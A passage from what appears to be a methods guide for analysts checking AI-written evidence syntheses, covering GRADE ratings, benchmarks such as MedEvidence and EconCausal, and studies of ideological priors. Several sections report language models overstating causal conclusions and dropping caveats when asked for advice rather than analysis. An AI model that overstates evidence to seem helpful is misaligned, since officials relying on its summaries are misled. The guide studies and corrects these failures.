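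A synthesis can also wrongly give a report and a trial equal weight. The sentence "a randomised trial and a government report both found higher attendance" suggests two similar pieces of evidence. If the report only compares attendance before and after the programme, it belongs in a separate row with its design stated. If it only quotes the trial, it adds no evidence.

### Ask why the certainty is high or low

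Under GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty. Evidence from other designs traditionally starts at low, but reviewers who assess it with ROBINS-I can start at high and then lower the rating for confounding. Reviewers can lower the rating of either kind of evidence for five reasons.

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Teachers who wanted the programme to continue recorded the attendance |
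| Inconsistency | Attendance rose by 9 points in one district and 1 in another, and nobody can explain why |
| Indirectness | The trials took place in cities, but the question is about rural girls |
| Imprecision | The interval includes both worthwhile and negligible effects |
| Publication bias | A registry lists four finished trials with no published results |

A serious problem lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two. Reviewers can also raise the rating, mainly for studies without random assignment, if the effect is very large, if larger payments produce larger effects, or if the remaining confounding would have hidden the effect. For example, if the families who received transfers lived farther from school and attendance still rose, distance cannot explain the rise.

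The rating depends on what the conclusion claims. The interval in the three-trial example runs from 1.0 to 6.4 points, so imprecision matters little if the claim is only that attendance rises. It matters more if the finance ministry needs a rise of at least 3 points, because the true effect could easily be smaller. A careful synthesis might therefore say that transfers "probably" raise attendance and "may" raise it by 3 points or more.

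An assistant that writes "moderate certainty" should be able to say which reason lowered the rating and which studies raised the concern. Citing one good trial is not enough, because the rating applies to the whole body of evidence. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, models rated the strength of evidence much as the specialists did, but they judged individual papers, which is a different task from judging a group of papers that disagree.

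### Whether models reach the reviewers' conclusions

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) tested that task directly. Its benchmark, MedEvidence, contains 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same under one treatment compared with another. The models could also answer "uncertain effect", meaning that reviewers had analysed the data but couldn't draw a conclusion, or "insufficient data".

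The researchers gave 25 models the studies behind each conclusion, so they didn't have to search for them. Human annotators kept a question only if the studies that reported the necessary numbers carried at least 75% of the weight in the review's analysis. DeepSeek V3 scored highest, matching the reviewers on 62.4% of questions. GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%, but the difference is too small to rank one model above the other. Models built to reason at length were not consistently better, and extra medical training did not help.

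All the models did worst when the correct answer was "uncertain effect". They seldom gave that answer and often gave "no difference" instead. The two answers have very different consequences for an official, because "no difference" suggests that a policy doesn't work, while "uncertain effect" suggests that nobody knows yet.

One question was whether more cardiac arrest patients survive to leave hospital when untrained bystanders press on the chest continuously than when they pause for rescue breaths. None of the three trials found a significant difference. A model made the vote-counting error by noting the similar survival rates in all three and answering "no difference". The Cochrane reviewers had pooled the trials and found that survival was 21% higher with continuous compressions, with an interval from 1% to 46%.

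The same review also shows when not to pool. According to *What do Cochrane systematic reviews say about cardiac arrest management?*, the three bystander trials had 3,031 participants. A fourth trial, with 23,711 participants, tested the techniques when performed by trained professionals and found no significant difference. The reviewers analysed the two groups separately. A single average would have mostly reflected the professionals' result and could have hidden the benefit of simpler instructions for bystanders.

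In other cases the models gave too much weight to a significant result. One question was whether starting HIV treatment early raises the risk of a dangerous inflammatory reaction. One study found no significant difference and the other found a higher risk, so a model answered "higher". The reviewers called the effect uncertain because there were few cases, the confidence intervals were wide, and the diagnosis was rather subjective and made by people who knew each patient's treatment.

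DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every source agreed with the review's conclusion and 41% of the time when none did. These figures exaggerate the effect of disagreement because Polzak and colleagues judged whether a source agreed by having DeepSeek V3 answer the question from that source alone. For a question with only one source, "full agreement" meant the model had already answered correctly. Clinicians who checked a sample of these judgements agreed with the model 74% of the time. The result still fits the chest-compression case, where no single trial showed the answer.

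The researchers tried a prompt that made the models describe each study's design and population and grade its evidence. The models still did worse where the evidence was weaker, and DeepSeek V3's overall performance fell by nearly 20%.

### How much weight MedEvidence can bear

Full text was available for only 114 of the 329 articles, and the models received abstracts for the rest. This is a reason to doubt the results on uncertain effects, because an abstract may not mention that assessors knew who had received the treatment. But the missing full texts do not explain most of the errors. DeepSeek V3 scored 64% on questions with only abstracts and 46% on those with only full texts, perhaps because the longer documents were harder to use or the questions were harder.

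Experts also struggled with the questions. Three clinicians answered 20 each, spending about 10 minutes per question, and none scored above 75%. Their average was 72%, with a margin of error of about 11 points, which is too wide to firmly establish that hurried clinicians beat the best model. Both fell well short of the original reviewers, who had far more time and information.

The models are also old. Joshi and colleagues later tested GPT-5, released in August 2025, and it scored 66.2%. Their own system, which organises the evidence in a table before answering, scored 71.5% even though it ran on the older GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it. Organising the evidence this way may therefore help as much as using a newer model. Nobody appears to have published a MedEvidence score for a model released in 2026, and current models could do considerably better.

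*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested a similar skill by having models write the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses. Even when given the right studies, the best model scored 3.17 out of 5. Both tests come from medicine, where trials usually share outcomes and report them in standard ways. Policy questions may well be harder, because cash-transfer evaluations vary more and MedEvidence included only reviews with 12 or fewer studies.

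### Systems that calculate the average

Some AI systems now pool results with statistical code, which should prevent simple vote counting. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches for studies, extracts their effects and runs a random-effects analysis. They used it to test whether messages written by language models persuade people more than other messages, most of which were written by humans. From 20 effects in 8 studies, it estimated an advantage of 0.143 standard deviations (interval 0.059 to 0.226), whereas an earlier expert review had estimated 0.020.

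Taherinezhad and colleagues call this close agreement because the gap is smaller than 0.20, a tolerance from earlier research on reanalyses, but that tolerance is larger than either estimate. The interval for all studies in the expert review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), is −0.048 to 0.099, which includes zero. An official would conclude from this review that there is no detectable difference, but from the other synthesis that the models are more persuasive.

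Some of the gap may count in the system's favor, because it found one study that appeared after the experts' search and another in a source they had not searched. But it also included a study of which messages people preferred, although the question was about persuasion. The expert review's lead author judged that study not directly relevant, and correct arithmetic cannot fix the error of including it.

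The analyst should therefore ask for the code and for a table with one row per independent trial, showing its effect, standard error and weight. She can enter the formulas above in a spreadsheet and recalculate the average, leaving out one trial at a time. In the three-trial example, the interval stays above zero whichever trial she drops, but its lower end falls as low as 0.3 points. If dropping one trial would reverse the conclusion, the briefing should name that trial, and she should read it in full.

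## Checking whether the evidence supports a causal conclusion, and where

A correctly pooled estimate can still be reported misleadingly. The three small trials of cash transfers gave an average rise in attendance of 3.7 percentage points. An assistant could report this as "transfers may help", "transfers raise attendance" or "transfers would raise attendance in the northern provinces", but the evidence does not support all three equally. The analyst can check whether the study designs justify the strength of the wording, then compare the places studied with the place where the official wants to act.

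### Compare the wording with the design

Each claim record already has a wording level, from 0 (the two things occur together) to 4 (the policy will work in a new place). The analyst now sets a ceiling for each claim, the highest level its evidence supports. She can find most of what she needs in her notes on bias and certainty.

| Evidence behind the claim | Ceiling | Wording it supports |
|---|---|---|
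| Applicants compared with non-applicants, or one district before and after | 0 | "Attendance was higher among girls whose families received transfers" |
| A difference-in-differences or similar study with a doubtful assumption | 1 | "Transfers may raise attendance" |
| Sound studies with an imprecise or somewhat inconsistent result | 2 | "Transfers probably raise attendance" |
| Several sound studies with a precise and consistent result | 3 | "Transfers raised attendance where researchers studied them" |
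| The same, plus good reasons to think the new place is similar | 4 | "Transfers would raise attendance here" |

These ceilings are a rule of thumb, and a proper GRADE rating should override them. They apply to the whole body of evidence, not to single studies. The test itself is a subtraction:

gap = wording level − ceiling

In the earlier example, the assistant wrote that attendance rose "thanks to the programme", which is level 3. The study compared the district only with itself two years earlier, so the ceiling is 0 and the gap is 3. The analyst can close the gap by writing that attendance rose from 68% to 77% while the programme was running. The gap can also be negative. If an assistant writes that transfers "are associated with" attendance when the trials support "probably raise", the gap is −2, and an official might reject a policy that works.

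Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a similar method on studies of interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside AI models. They scored 186 claims from 50 papers on a three-step ladder. The lowest step is association (girls with transfers attend more), the next is intervention (giving transfers changes attendance), and the highest is the counterfactual (this girl would have left school without the transfer). Each claim got one score for its wording and another for what its method can establish. Of the claims they could score, 53.5% were worded at a higher step than the method can establish.

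That percentage depends heavily on who does the scoring. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main scores with human oversight. When seven models repeated the exercise with fixed instructions, the share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% across models. All seven agreed on the method's step for 70% of claims, but on the wording's step for only 34%. The strength of wording is therefore harder to judge than the type of study, so two people should score it independently, using the exact words in the claim record. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues also ignored hedges, so they scored "may encode" the same as "encodes". An analyst should count hedges, because an official will read "may raise" and "raises" differently.

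Their ladder is too coarse for policy research because it scores a method by its type. A trial in which officials redrew the lottery would be on the same step as a well-run one, so the ceiling has to take account of the risk of bias. Software is unlikely to be enough on its own either. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports that, in tests of automatic exaggeration detection on press releases, the hardest pairs were those in which one text stated a cause directly and the other only indirectly. Many of the gaps that matter in a briefing are of that kind.

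### How often AI summaries go further than their sources

The best-known test of overstatement concerns how broadly a summary words its conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They classed a conclusion as broad if it had at least one of three features:

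- it described a whole category without a quantifier, as in "transfers help girls";
- it put a past result into the present tense;
- it turned a finding into a recommendation.

Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion. The models' summaries of those abstracts contained one far more often, and for most models the rate rose further when the prompt included instructions not to introduce inaccuracies.

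| Model | Broad conclusions, simple prompt | Broad conclusions, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared some of the models with experts who write article summaries for physicians. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The gap might have been smaller if the comparison had been with university press officers.

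These figures do not measure causal overstatement directly. A summary that changes "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as broader, although both phrases are at level 0. Some changes also affected the causal claim. In one abstract, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, but ChatGPT-4o wrote that every healthy choice "significantly lowers" the risk, which raises the wording from level 0 to level 3. The researchers also took the original abstracts as the standard without asking whether their conclusions were justified.

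Nobody appears to have repeated the test on current models, but two later studies using other methods point the same way. In *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), 432 people and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, rated one-sentence findings such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople rated such unqualified sentences as more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. This might help explain why models write such sentences so often, although rating a sentence and writing one are different tasks.

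*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven newer systems that search for sources and write long reports. For each main conclusion, one AI agent searched the report's cited documents for support and another searched for anything that limited or contradicted it. A language model then scored how far the conclusion went beyond that evidence. On the largest of four sets of questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions were materially too strong, compared with 52% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's.

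The score is broader than the wording test because it also covers omitted conditions and ignored disagreements. The tasks were general research reports. Claude models did best in the 2025 test and GPT models did best in this one, so a maker's past record is not a good reason to choose an assistant. An analyst can still do the second agent's job herself by searching each cited study for the sentence that most limits the claim.

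The wording test is worth applying to this research too. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in AI evaluation stretch a finding about a particular model into a claim about AI in general.

### How a request for advice affects caution

Officials often ask an assistant what to do, and a request for advice may produce fewer caveats than a request for analysis. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, studied causal caution, which means declining to draw a causal conclusion from evidence that shows only an association, and explaining why. He wrote six business scenarios, each with a statistic that could not establish a cause. In one, firms that had adopted generative AI had 15% lower labour costs, but they also differed from other firms in size and industry. In another, a firm wrote reports 40% faster after adopting AI, but it had improved its workflow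 at the same time.

Each scenario had an academic and an advisory version. The academic prompt asked the model to examine the data "academically and logically from the perspective of causal relationships". The advisory prompt asked what management should do, in a form suitable for a management meeting. Four models answered each version ten times, for a total of 480 answers. An answer counted as cautious only if it named a specific problem, such as a confounding factor or reverse causation, rather than giving a vague warning like "please consider carefully".

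In a second experiment, Okumura collected new advisory answers and followed each with one sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

| Model | Cautious, academic | Cautious, advisory | Cautious after the request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
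| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

The differences are very large, but the prompts differ in more than their framing. Only the academic prompt mentions causal relationships, so some of the fall may be because models discuss causation when asked about it. A fairer comparison would ask for an academic summary without mentioning causes.

The form of the request for advice also seems to matter. Under the advisory framing, 34 of the 35 cautious answers came from the one scenario that ended by asking "How should we judge this?" The other five scenarios asked for help with a proposal or a presentation, and only 1 of their 200 answers was cautious. An open question may preserve much of the caution. But Okumura noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, and because only one scenario asked an open question, he could not separate the effect of the question from the effect of the topic.

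The measurement also has weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.7 scored every answer, including its own. Okumura scored 50 answers without seeing the model's scores and agreed with 90% of them, but all 50 were advisory answers from Claude Opus 4.7. Ten answers to the same prompt provide less information than answers to ten different prompts, so the sample is closer to six scenarios than to 480 independent cases.

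### Whether the request to reconsider reveals caution or cues it

Okumura interprets the recovery as a sign that the models could be cautious all along and that pressure to be helpful had suppressed their caution. The first claim is well supported, because his follow-up did not mention confounding, reverse causation or control groups, and the models' responses still discussed them.

The experiment cannot show that the models were responding to flaws in the evidence. Caution was the right answer in all six scenarios, so a model that lists possible confounders whenever someone mentions causation would have scored just as well. Okumura also did not test whether pressure to be helpful caused the original lack of caution. He observed only the models' answers and acknowledges that his explanation goes beyond them.

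A better experiment would add scenarios with sound evidence, such as a large, well-run randomised trial. It would also include a neutral follow-up that says only "Please reconsider this judgment." The most informative result would then be a difference:

discrimination = caution when the evidence is weak − caution when the evidence is sound

Suppose a model is cautious about 95% of the weak scenarios after the follow-up. If it is also cautious about 90% of the sound ones, discrimination is only 5 points, and the follow-up mostly prompts caution regardless of the evidence. If it is cautious about only 10% of the sound ones, discrimination is 85 points, and its caution is useful information about the evidence.

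*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) reports a related experiment that gives some support to the idea that models leave out judgements they can make. Zyskind took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers and tested whether models would say that nobody had studied them yet. When asked for that judgement separately, GPT-6 Astra judged 98% of the questions correctly, but it plainly stated that the question was unstudied in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Building the answer from the separate judgement and separate checks of the cited papers raised this to 95%. Zyskind also included a partial control, which Okumura lacked. When models were given papers that did answer a question, they correctly identified it as studied in 88% to 100% of ordinary answers.

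An analyst should therefore ask about causation separately, preferably in a new session and before anyone requests a recommendation. She could ask, "What is the strongest causal claim that these study designs support, and which feature of each study limits it?" An assistant asked for limits will raise objections even to good studies, so she should check each objection against the paper. She should give little weight to "there may be confounding" on its own, but she can look up a specific claim such as "the province built 40 schools in the same year."

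It is less clear how well findings from business scenarios apply to policy questions. The logical problems are the same, since comparing firms that chose to adopt AI with firms that didn't is much like comparing families that applied for transfers with families that didn't. But a policy assistant usually reads whole studies, with methods sections and lists of limitations, whereas the models in Okumura's study were given a short description of one statistic. All six scenarios concerned the benefits of AI, a subject on which training data may include a lot of promotional writing, and all the prompts were in Japanese. It is reasonable to expect some loss of caution when a ministry asks for a recommendation, but the size of the loss could be quite different from what Okumura found.

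### Compare the place studied with the place that matters

Level 4 claims need a second test, because even a perfect trial shows only what happened where the researchers ran it. To judge whether a similar effect is likely in another place, the analyst can compare that place with the trial site on five points.

| What to compare | Why it could change the effect of cash transfers |
|---|---|
| Institutions | Transfers help families pay school fees only where schools charge them |
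| Enforcement | If payments arrive months late, families are not getting the policy that researchers tested |
| Baseline level | Where 97% of girls already attend, attendance cannot rise by 9 points |
| Population | Older girls may leave school to marry or work, which a small payment may not prevent |
| Scale | A pilot in 100 villages can fill empty seats, but a national programme may overcrowd classrooms |

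Two places differ in many ways, most of which don't affect whether a finding from one applies to the other. To identify the differences that matter, the analyst needs to know how the policy is supposed to work. If transfers raise attendance mainly by covering school fees, a difference in fees matters a great deal and a difference in local language probably doesn't. If the assistant supplied the mechanism without a source, the analyst should look for studies that tested it before relying on it.

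Sometimes she can adjust the estimate. Suppose a trial found that transfers raised attendance by 8 points among girls who lived near a school and by 2 points among those who lived far away. The expected effect in a new place is then:

expected effect = (share living near × 8) + (share living far away × 2)

If 80% of girls in the trial district lived near a school, the average effect there was 6.8 points. If only 25% do in the northern provinces, the expected effect there is 3.5 points. This calculation assumes that distance is the only difference that matters. It also requires separate estimates for girls who live near a school and girls who don't, which are less precise than the overall estimate. Even with these limits, 3.5 is a better estimate for the briefing than 6.8.

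Economists have long warned against assuming that a policy's effects in one setting will carry over to another. Lee and colleagues cite Vivalt's *How much can we generalize from impact evaluations?* (2020) and Pritchett and Sandefur's *Learning from experiments when context matters* (2015) on this problem. Lee and colleagues also matched 415 pairs of published findings on the same or a comparable policy and outcome in two settings. The signs of the effects differed in 124 pairs, or 30%, and in 50 of these one study reported an increase and the other a decrease. The 30% is a rough estimate, and the true rate of disagreement could be lower, since each pair consists of papers linked by a citation and journals may be more willing to publish a second study if it contradicts the first.

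### How well models predict effects in a new setting

Lee and colleagues collected these findings for EconCausal, their benchmark of economic reasoning. They started with 5,006 working papers that later appeared in eight leading economics and finance journals. GPT-5 mini extracted each policy or other cause, its outcome and the sign of the effect. Further steps added the setting and the identification strategy. Three other models then scored every finding on six criteria, such as whether the paper presented it as causal, and the researchers dropped the 27% that scored too low. This left 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers. The three economists who rejected about one in seven of the filtered findings checked a sample of 206, and two of them were EconCausal co-authors.

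The researchers tested 19 models on three tasks:

1. Predict the sign of an effect from a description of the setting.
2. Predict the sign in a target setting after seeing the finding of a related source study from elsewhere.
3. Do the same after seeing a source finding whose sign the researchers had deliberately changed.

In one example of the second task, the model is given the result of an experiment in Jiangxi, China, in which higher subsidies increased insurance take-up. It then has to predict the effect of higher subsidies on an American insurance exchange.

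On the second task, the models were right 75% of the time on average, but always copying the source study's sign would have scored 70%. When the source and target signs differed, average accuracy fell to 44%, and the models wrongly gave the source study's sign as often as they gave the right answer.

The researchers also ran the test without the source study, and with an unrelated finding in its place.

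| What the model saw | Accuracy when the two signs agreed | Accuracy when they differed |
|---|---|---|
| Target setting only | 83% | 56% |
| Target setting and an unrelated finding | 79% | 52% |
| Target setting and the related finding | 88% | 44% |

Any forecaster who learns from related studies will do worse on the cases where those studies point the wrong way, so the drop from 56% to 44% does not by itself prove bad reasoning. But good use of a related finding should produce a larger gain on the other cases, and here overall accuracy was 75% with or without it. On average, the models therefore gave the finding too much weight in the cases where the setting should have changed their answer.

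The third task supports this interpretation. When the researchers changed only the stated sign of the source finding, the models' predictions for the target changed in 49% of cases. An assistant that misreads the sign of a study's finding could therefore also mispredict the effect in a new place.

Longer descriptions and more reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. Adding the target setting to a bare question raised accuracy by about 6 points, but lengthening the descriptions of both settings from 100 to 300 words added less than 1 point. In tests on smaller samples, a little reasoning helped GPT-5, but more reasoning did not consistently help further. An analyst should probably give the assistant the few differences between the settings that she thinks matter, such as fees and distance to school, instead of a long country profile.

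These averages hide large differences between models, because the 19 included some very small ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% on the second task and 81% when the signs differed. The next best model on those harder pairs, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 66%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score was 82% on a separate set of 101 pairs whose target papers appeared after August 2025. Models are less likely to have seen these papers in training. The set was small and contained different pairs, so the lower score could be due to chance, but Gemini may also have scored higher on the original pairs partly because it remembered papers from training. Its results still show that the average weakness is not a fixed limit of language models.

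Across the tasks, the models correctly predicted only 19% of the results that researchers had reported as not statistically significant, compared with 78% of increases and 64% of decreases. An official will therefore rarely learn from an assistant's forecasts that a study there might find no statistically significant effect.

Three economists also answered ten questions on each task. On the second task they scored 70%, compared with 69% for the commercial models on the same questions, and they outscored the models by 47% to 36% when the signs differed. On the third task they scored 23%, compared with 50% for the models, perhaps because people also tend to trust a finding they have just been given. The samples are far too small to rank economists against models, but the scores suggest that predicting effects across settings is hard for experts too.

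### Why one study's estimate is an imperfect answer key

Lee and colleagues checked each prediction against the reported sign of the target study's preferred estimate. The true effect may differ from what that one study found.

Chance alone can produce different signs. In the earlier example, a trial with a standard error of 2.5 points had a 36% chance of detecting a true effect of 4 points. If researchers ran two such trials in identical places, there would be a 46% chance (2 × 0.36 × 0.64) that one reported an increase and the other no significant effect. EconCausal would record this as a difference between settings, and a model that correctly predicted an increase in both places would lose a mark. In 74 of the 124 pairs with different signs, at least one study reported no significant effect or a mixed one, so some of those differences may be due to chance.

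The 50 outright reversals are a better test of whether AI models respond to the setting, because they are less likely to depend on which estimates happened to reach statistical significance. In these cases, seeing the related study lowered accuracy by 17 points. This supports the conclusion that the models rely too much on that study, although authors' choices can also produce a reversal. Economists usually estimate several versions of a statistical model and present one as their main result, and another team might reasonably prefer a version with a different sign.

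The pairs are not always perfect matches either. The three economists checked ten proposed pairs, and a majority agreed with the automatic filter on eight. The models had the same difficulty when the matching was stricter, but the sample shrank from 415 pairs to 170 and then to 17.

The sign of an effect also doesn't show its size, so a model that predicted "increase" would be marked correct even if attendance rose by only half a percentage point. For a level 4 claim, the analyst should therefore ask for a range of likely effects in the new place and the reasons for it. In the distance-to-school example, she could write: "Transfers raised attendance by about 7 percentage points in the district studied. We expect roughly half that in the northern provinces, where fewer girls live near a school, and nobody has tested the policy there."

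## Measuring which way a model's prior expectations lean

When a model predicts that transfers will raise attendance in provinces where nobody has tested them, it relies partly on its prior expectation, the one it had before reading any study. That expectation can also affect a synthesis. An analyst can measure it by asking the model questions whose results she already knows and having it answer closed-book, with no documents or search.

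### Where prior expectations come from

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a large collection of text. If most pages about cash transfers describe successes, the model learns that "raise" is more likely than "do not affect" to follow "cash transfers". The number of pages is a poor guide to the evidence, because newspapers, charities and bloggers may retell one striking trial hundreds of times and ignore a dozen with less notable results.

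Publication bias makes research papers lopsided too. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) defines a "null result gap":

null result gap = share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful − share that are true or replicate

In the paper's example, these shares are 92% and 36%, a gap of 56 percentage points. The numbers are only illustrative, but any gap of this kind would train a model to predict effects too often.

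Training text also contains political opinions. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined samples of the training text for three open model families. Only about 5% of the documents from the first stage of training took a political side. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by ratios ranging from 1.7:1 to 6.3:1. On eight policy issues, the stances in the data and in the models correlated at 0.88. But eight issues is a small sample, and the datasets were too similar to show whether different text would have produced different views.

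Developers then train the model on sample conversations and on judgements about which answers are better. Training on these judgements can add a lean if the raters reward answers they agree with. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared three models before and after this later training. The early versions' views were near the centre of American opinion, and the finished versions' views were close to those of strong Democrats. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found a leftward shift. But early versions often ignore instructions or write incoherently, and *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) points out that this noise could make an existing lean look smaller than it is, so it is unclear how much each stage contributes. These studies also measure political opinions rather than predictions about what a policy does, so they cannot show whether a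 model misjudges evidence.

### Why a prior is not an error in itself

A prior learned from thousands of studies may be a good guide to the next one. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt gave six models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised trials, and asked for closed-book forecasts of the results. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers that appeared after its training data ended. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 from always predicting the average effect in the other papers. If attendance has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an error of 0.053 is about 1 point. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six, the ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained between 75% and 83%. Vivalt chose studies with detailed plans, and these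 studies may be easier to forecast than most.

A model that predicts reported effects well can still predict null results poorly. In *BioStudyBench*, Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions from 2,131 biomedical papers published after its training data ended. The model reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings. It still matched the direction and significance of 83% of the results that showed an effect, but only 16% of the null results. For 63 of the 104 papers with null findings, it predicted a significant effect.

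A model's conclusion may match its prior expectation because both are right. But suppose 80 of 100 programmes raise attendance and a model says "increase" for all 100. It would be right 80% of the time without helping an official identify the 20 programmes that don't raise attendance.

### Whether models favour government intervention

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models predict economic effects better when the evidence suits one side of a political argument. Four models, from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and Grok families, read the setting, policy and outcome of each published finding in the EconCausal benchmark, but not the result. The models then stated which sign a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect the effect to have. For example, a supporter of free markets would expect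 a higher minimum wage to reduce employment, while a supporter of intervention might expect employment to hold steady.

A majority vote among the four models determined which sign each side would expect. The two signs differed for 1,056 findings, which the researchers called contested. The published result matched the pro-government sign in 507 of these and the pro-market sign in 371. Twenty models then predicted the sign of each effect from a description of the setting, without seeing the study.

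The researchers used two measures:

accuracy gap = accuracy where the evidence favours intervention − accuracy where it favours markets

directional error score = 100 × (errors that favour intervention − errors that favour markets) ÷ all errors

If a model makes 20 errors, of which 12 favour intervention, 5 favour markets and 3 favour neither, its directional error score is 100 × (12 − 5) ÷ 20, or 35.

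| Models | Accuracy, evidence favours intervention | Accuracy, evidence favours markets | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 | 70.3% | 59.8% | +10.5 |
| 13 commercial models | 72.5% | 64.1% | +8.5 |
| 7 open models | 66.1% | 51.9% | +14.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B, the largest gap | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 |
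| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 |

Seventeen models did better where the evidence favours intervention. The other three leaned slightly the other way, but each of their gaps has a margin of error of 5 or 6 points, so they may not lean either way. The average gap was about 20 points in healthcare, 15 in welfare and redistribution, and 1 in trade, although the trade figure comes from only 38 findings.

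The directional error score averaged only about 4, partly because the set had more findings that favour intervention, which are the only ones where an error can favour markets. The average model made about 151 errors on the 507 findings that favour intervention and 149 on the 371 that favour markets. In a balanced sample with 352 findings on each side, it made about 109 errors on the findings that favour intervention and 143 on those that favour markets, and 18 of the 20 models had a positive score.

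Lee and colleagues also compared two Qwen models before and after instruction tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The gap was 10 to 12 points before tuning and 16 to 20 points after. In these models, at least, much of the gap seems to come from the original training text.

### How much of the gap is a lean

Models assigned the ideological labels and saw each paper's title, which can reveal the result. Two economics professors accepted 94% and 98% of the classifications in a sample of 126. But the professors were approving or rejecting the models' answers, which usually produces more agreement than labelling the findings without seeing those answers.

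A bigger problem is that 58% of the 878 results that matched one side favoured intervention. A model that had learned only this percentage, and guessed "pro-government" at random 58% of the time, would be right on 58% of the findings that favour intervention and 42% of those that favour markets. That is a gap of 16 points with no preference beyond what it learned from the literature. The real models' predictions favoured intervention 59.5% of the time, less than 2 points above the share in the evidence. Using a balanced sample does not rule out this explanation, because it changes the questions but not what the models have learned.

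Findings that favour markets might also be harder to predict. To test this, the researchers had GPT-5 mini rate the difficulty of every finding from 1 to 5, then matched findings by rating and topic. The gap fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points. However, GPT-5 mini was given the correct sign when rating each finding, and it was also one of the models tested. If it shares the lean, it may have rated pro-market findings as harder because they contradicted its expectations, in which case the matching would have hidden part of the gap. The ratings may equally have missed real differences in difficulty.

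Models were still more likely to answer correctly on pro-government results in a regression that controlled for the model, topic and difficulty rating. Also controlling for the sign of the effect reduced the estimate by 11%, but the odds of a correct answer were still about 50% higher for pro-government results. The gap persisted under five other versions of the prompt.

Most of the models tested were more likely to be wrong when the evidence favoured markets than when it favoured intervention, and neither the wording of the prompt nor the measured difficulty explains this gap. The study does not establish that the models prefer intervention, or that they lean much further than the literature does. The models had no studies to read, so the result describes their priors, not their syntheses. The gap tended to be smaller or reversed in more recent releases, so an analyst cannot assume that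 a current assistant leans the same way.

### Whether models fail on surprising results

A model might also lean towards whatever sounds plausible. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested this with 40 published policy evaluations, of which 13 had obvious results, 6 had ambiguous results and 21 had counter-intuitive results. In one counter-intuitive case, daycare centres in Israel began fining parents who collected their children late, and lateness increased. GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered a question about each evaluation ten times under each of five prompts, making 8,000 trials in total.

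In 26 cases, the models had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change. Asking them to reason step by step raised their accuracy on these cases by 27 percentage points when the result was obvious and by 14 when it was counter-intuitive. In the statistical analysis of all 40 cases, it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 17 for obvious results and by about 5 for counter-intuitive ones.

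Across all five prompts, however, the models did about as well on counter-intuitive directional questions (69% right) as on obvious ones (68%). Only eight directional cases were counter-intuitive, and the models did much worse on two of them, the daycare fines (39%) and American laws that make it easier to carry a concealed gun (38%). They averaged about 79% on the other six, which is better than on the obvious cases.

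The wording of the questions may explain some of this pattern. The prompts asked what would have happened without the policy, so a model had to reverse the sign of the policy's effect. Suppose a model wrongly expects fines to reduce lateness and also fails to reverse the sign. It answers "decrease", which is correct because lateness would have been lower without the fines. On an obvious question, the same mistake turns a correct expectation into a wrong answer. Step-by-step reasoning could therefore help more on obvious questions just by making the model more likely to reverse the sign.

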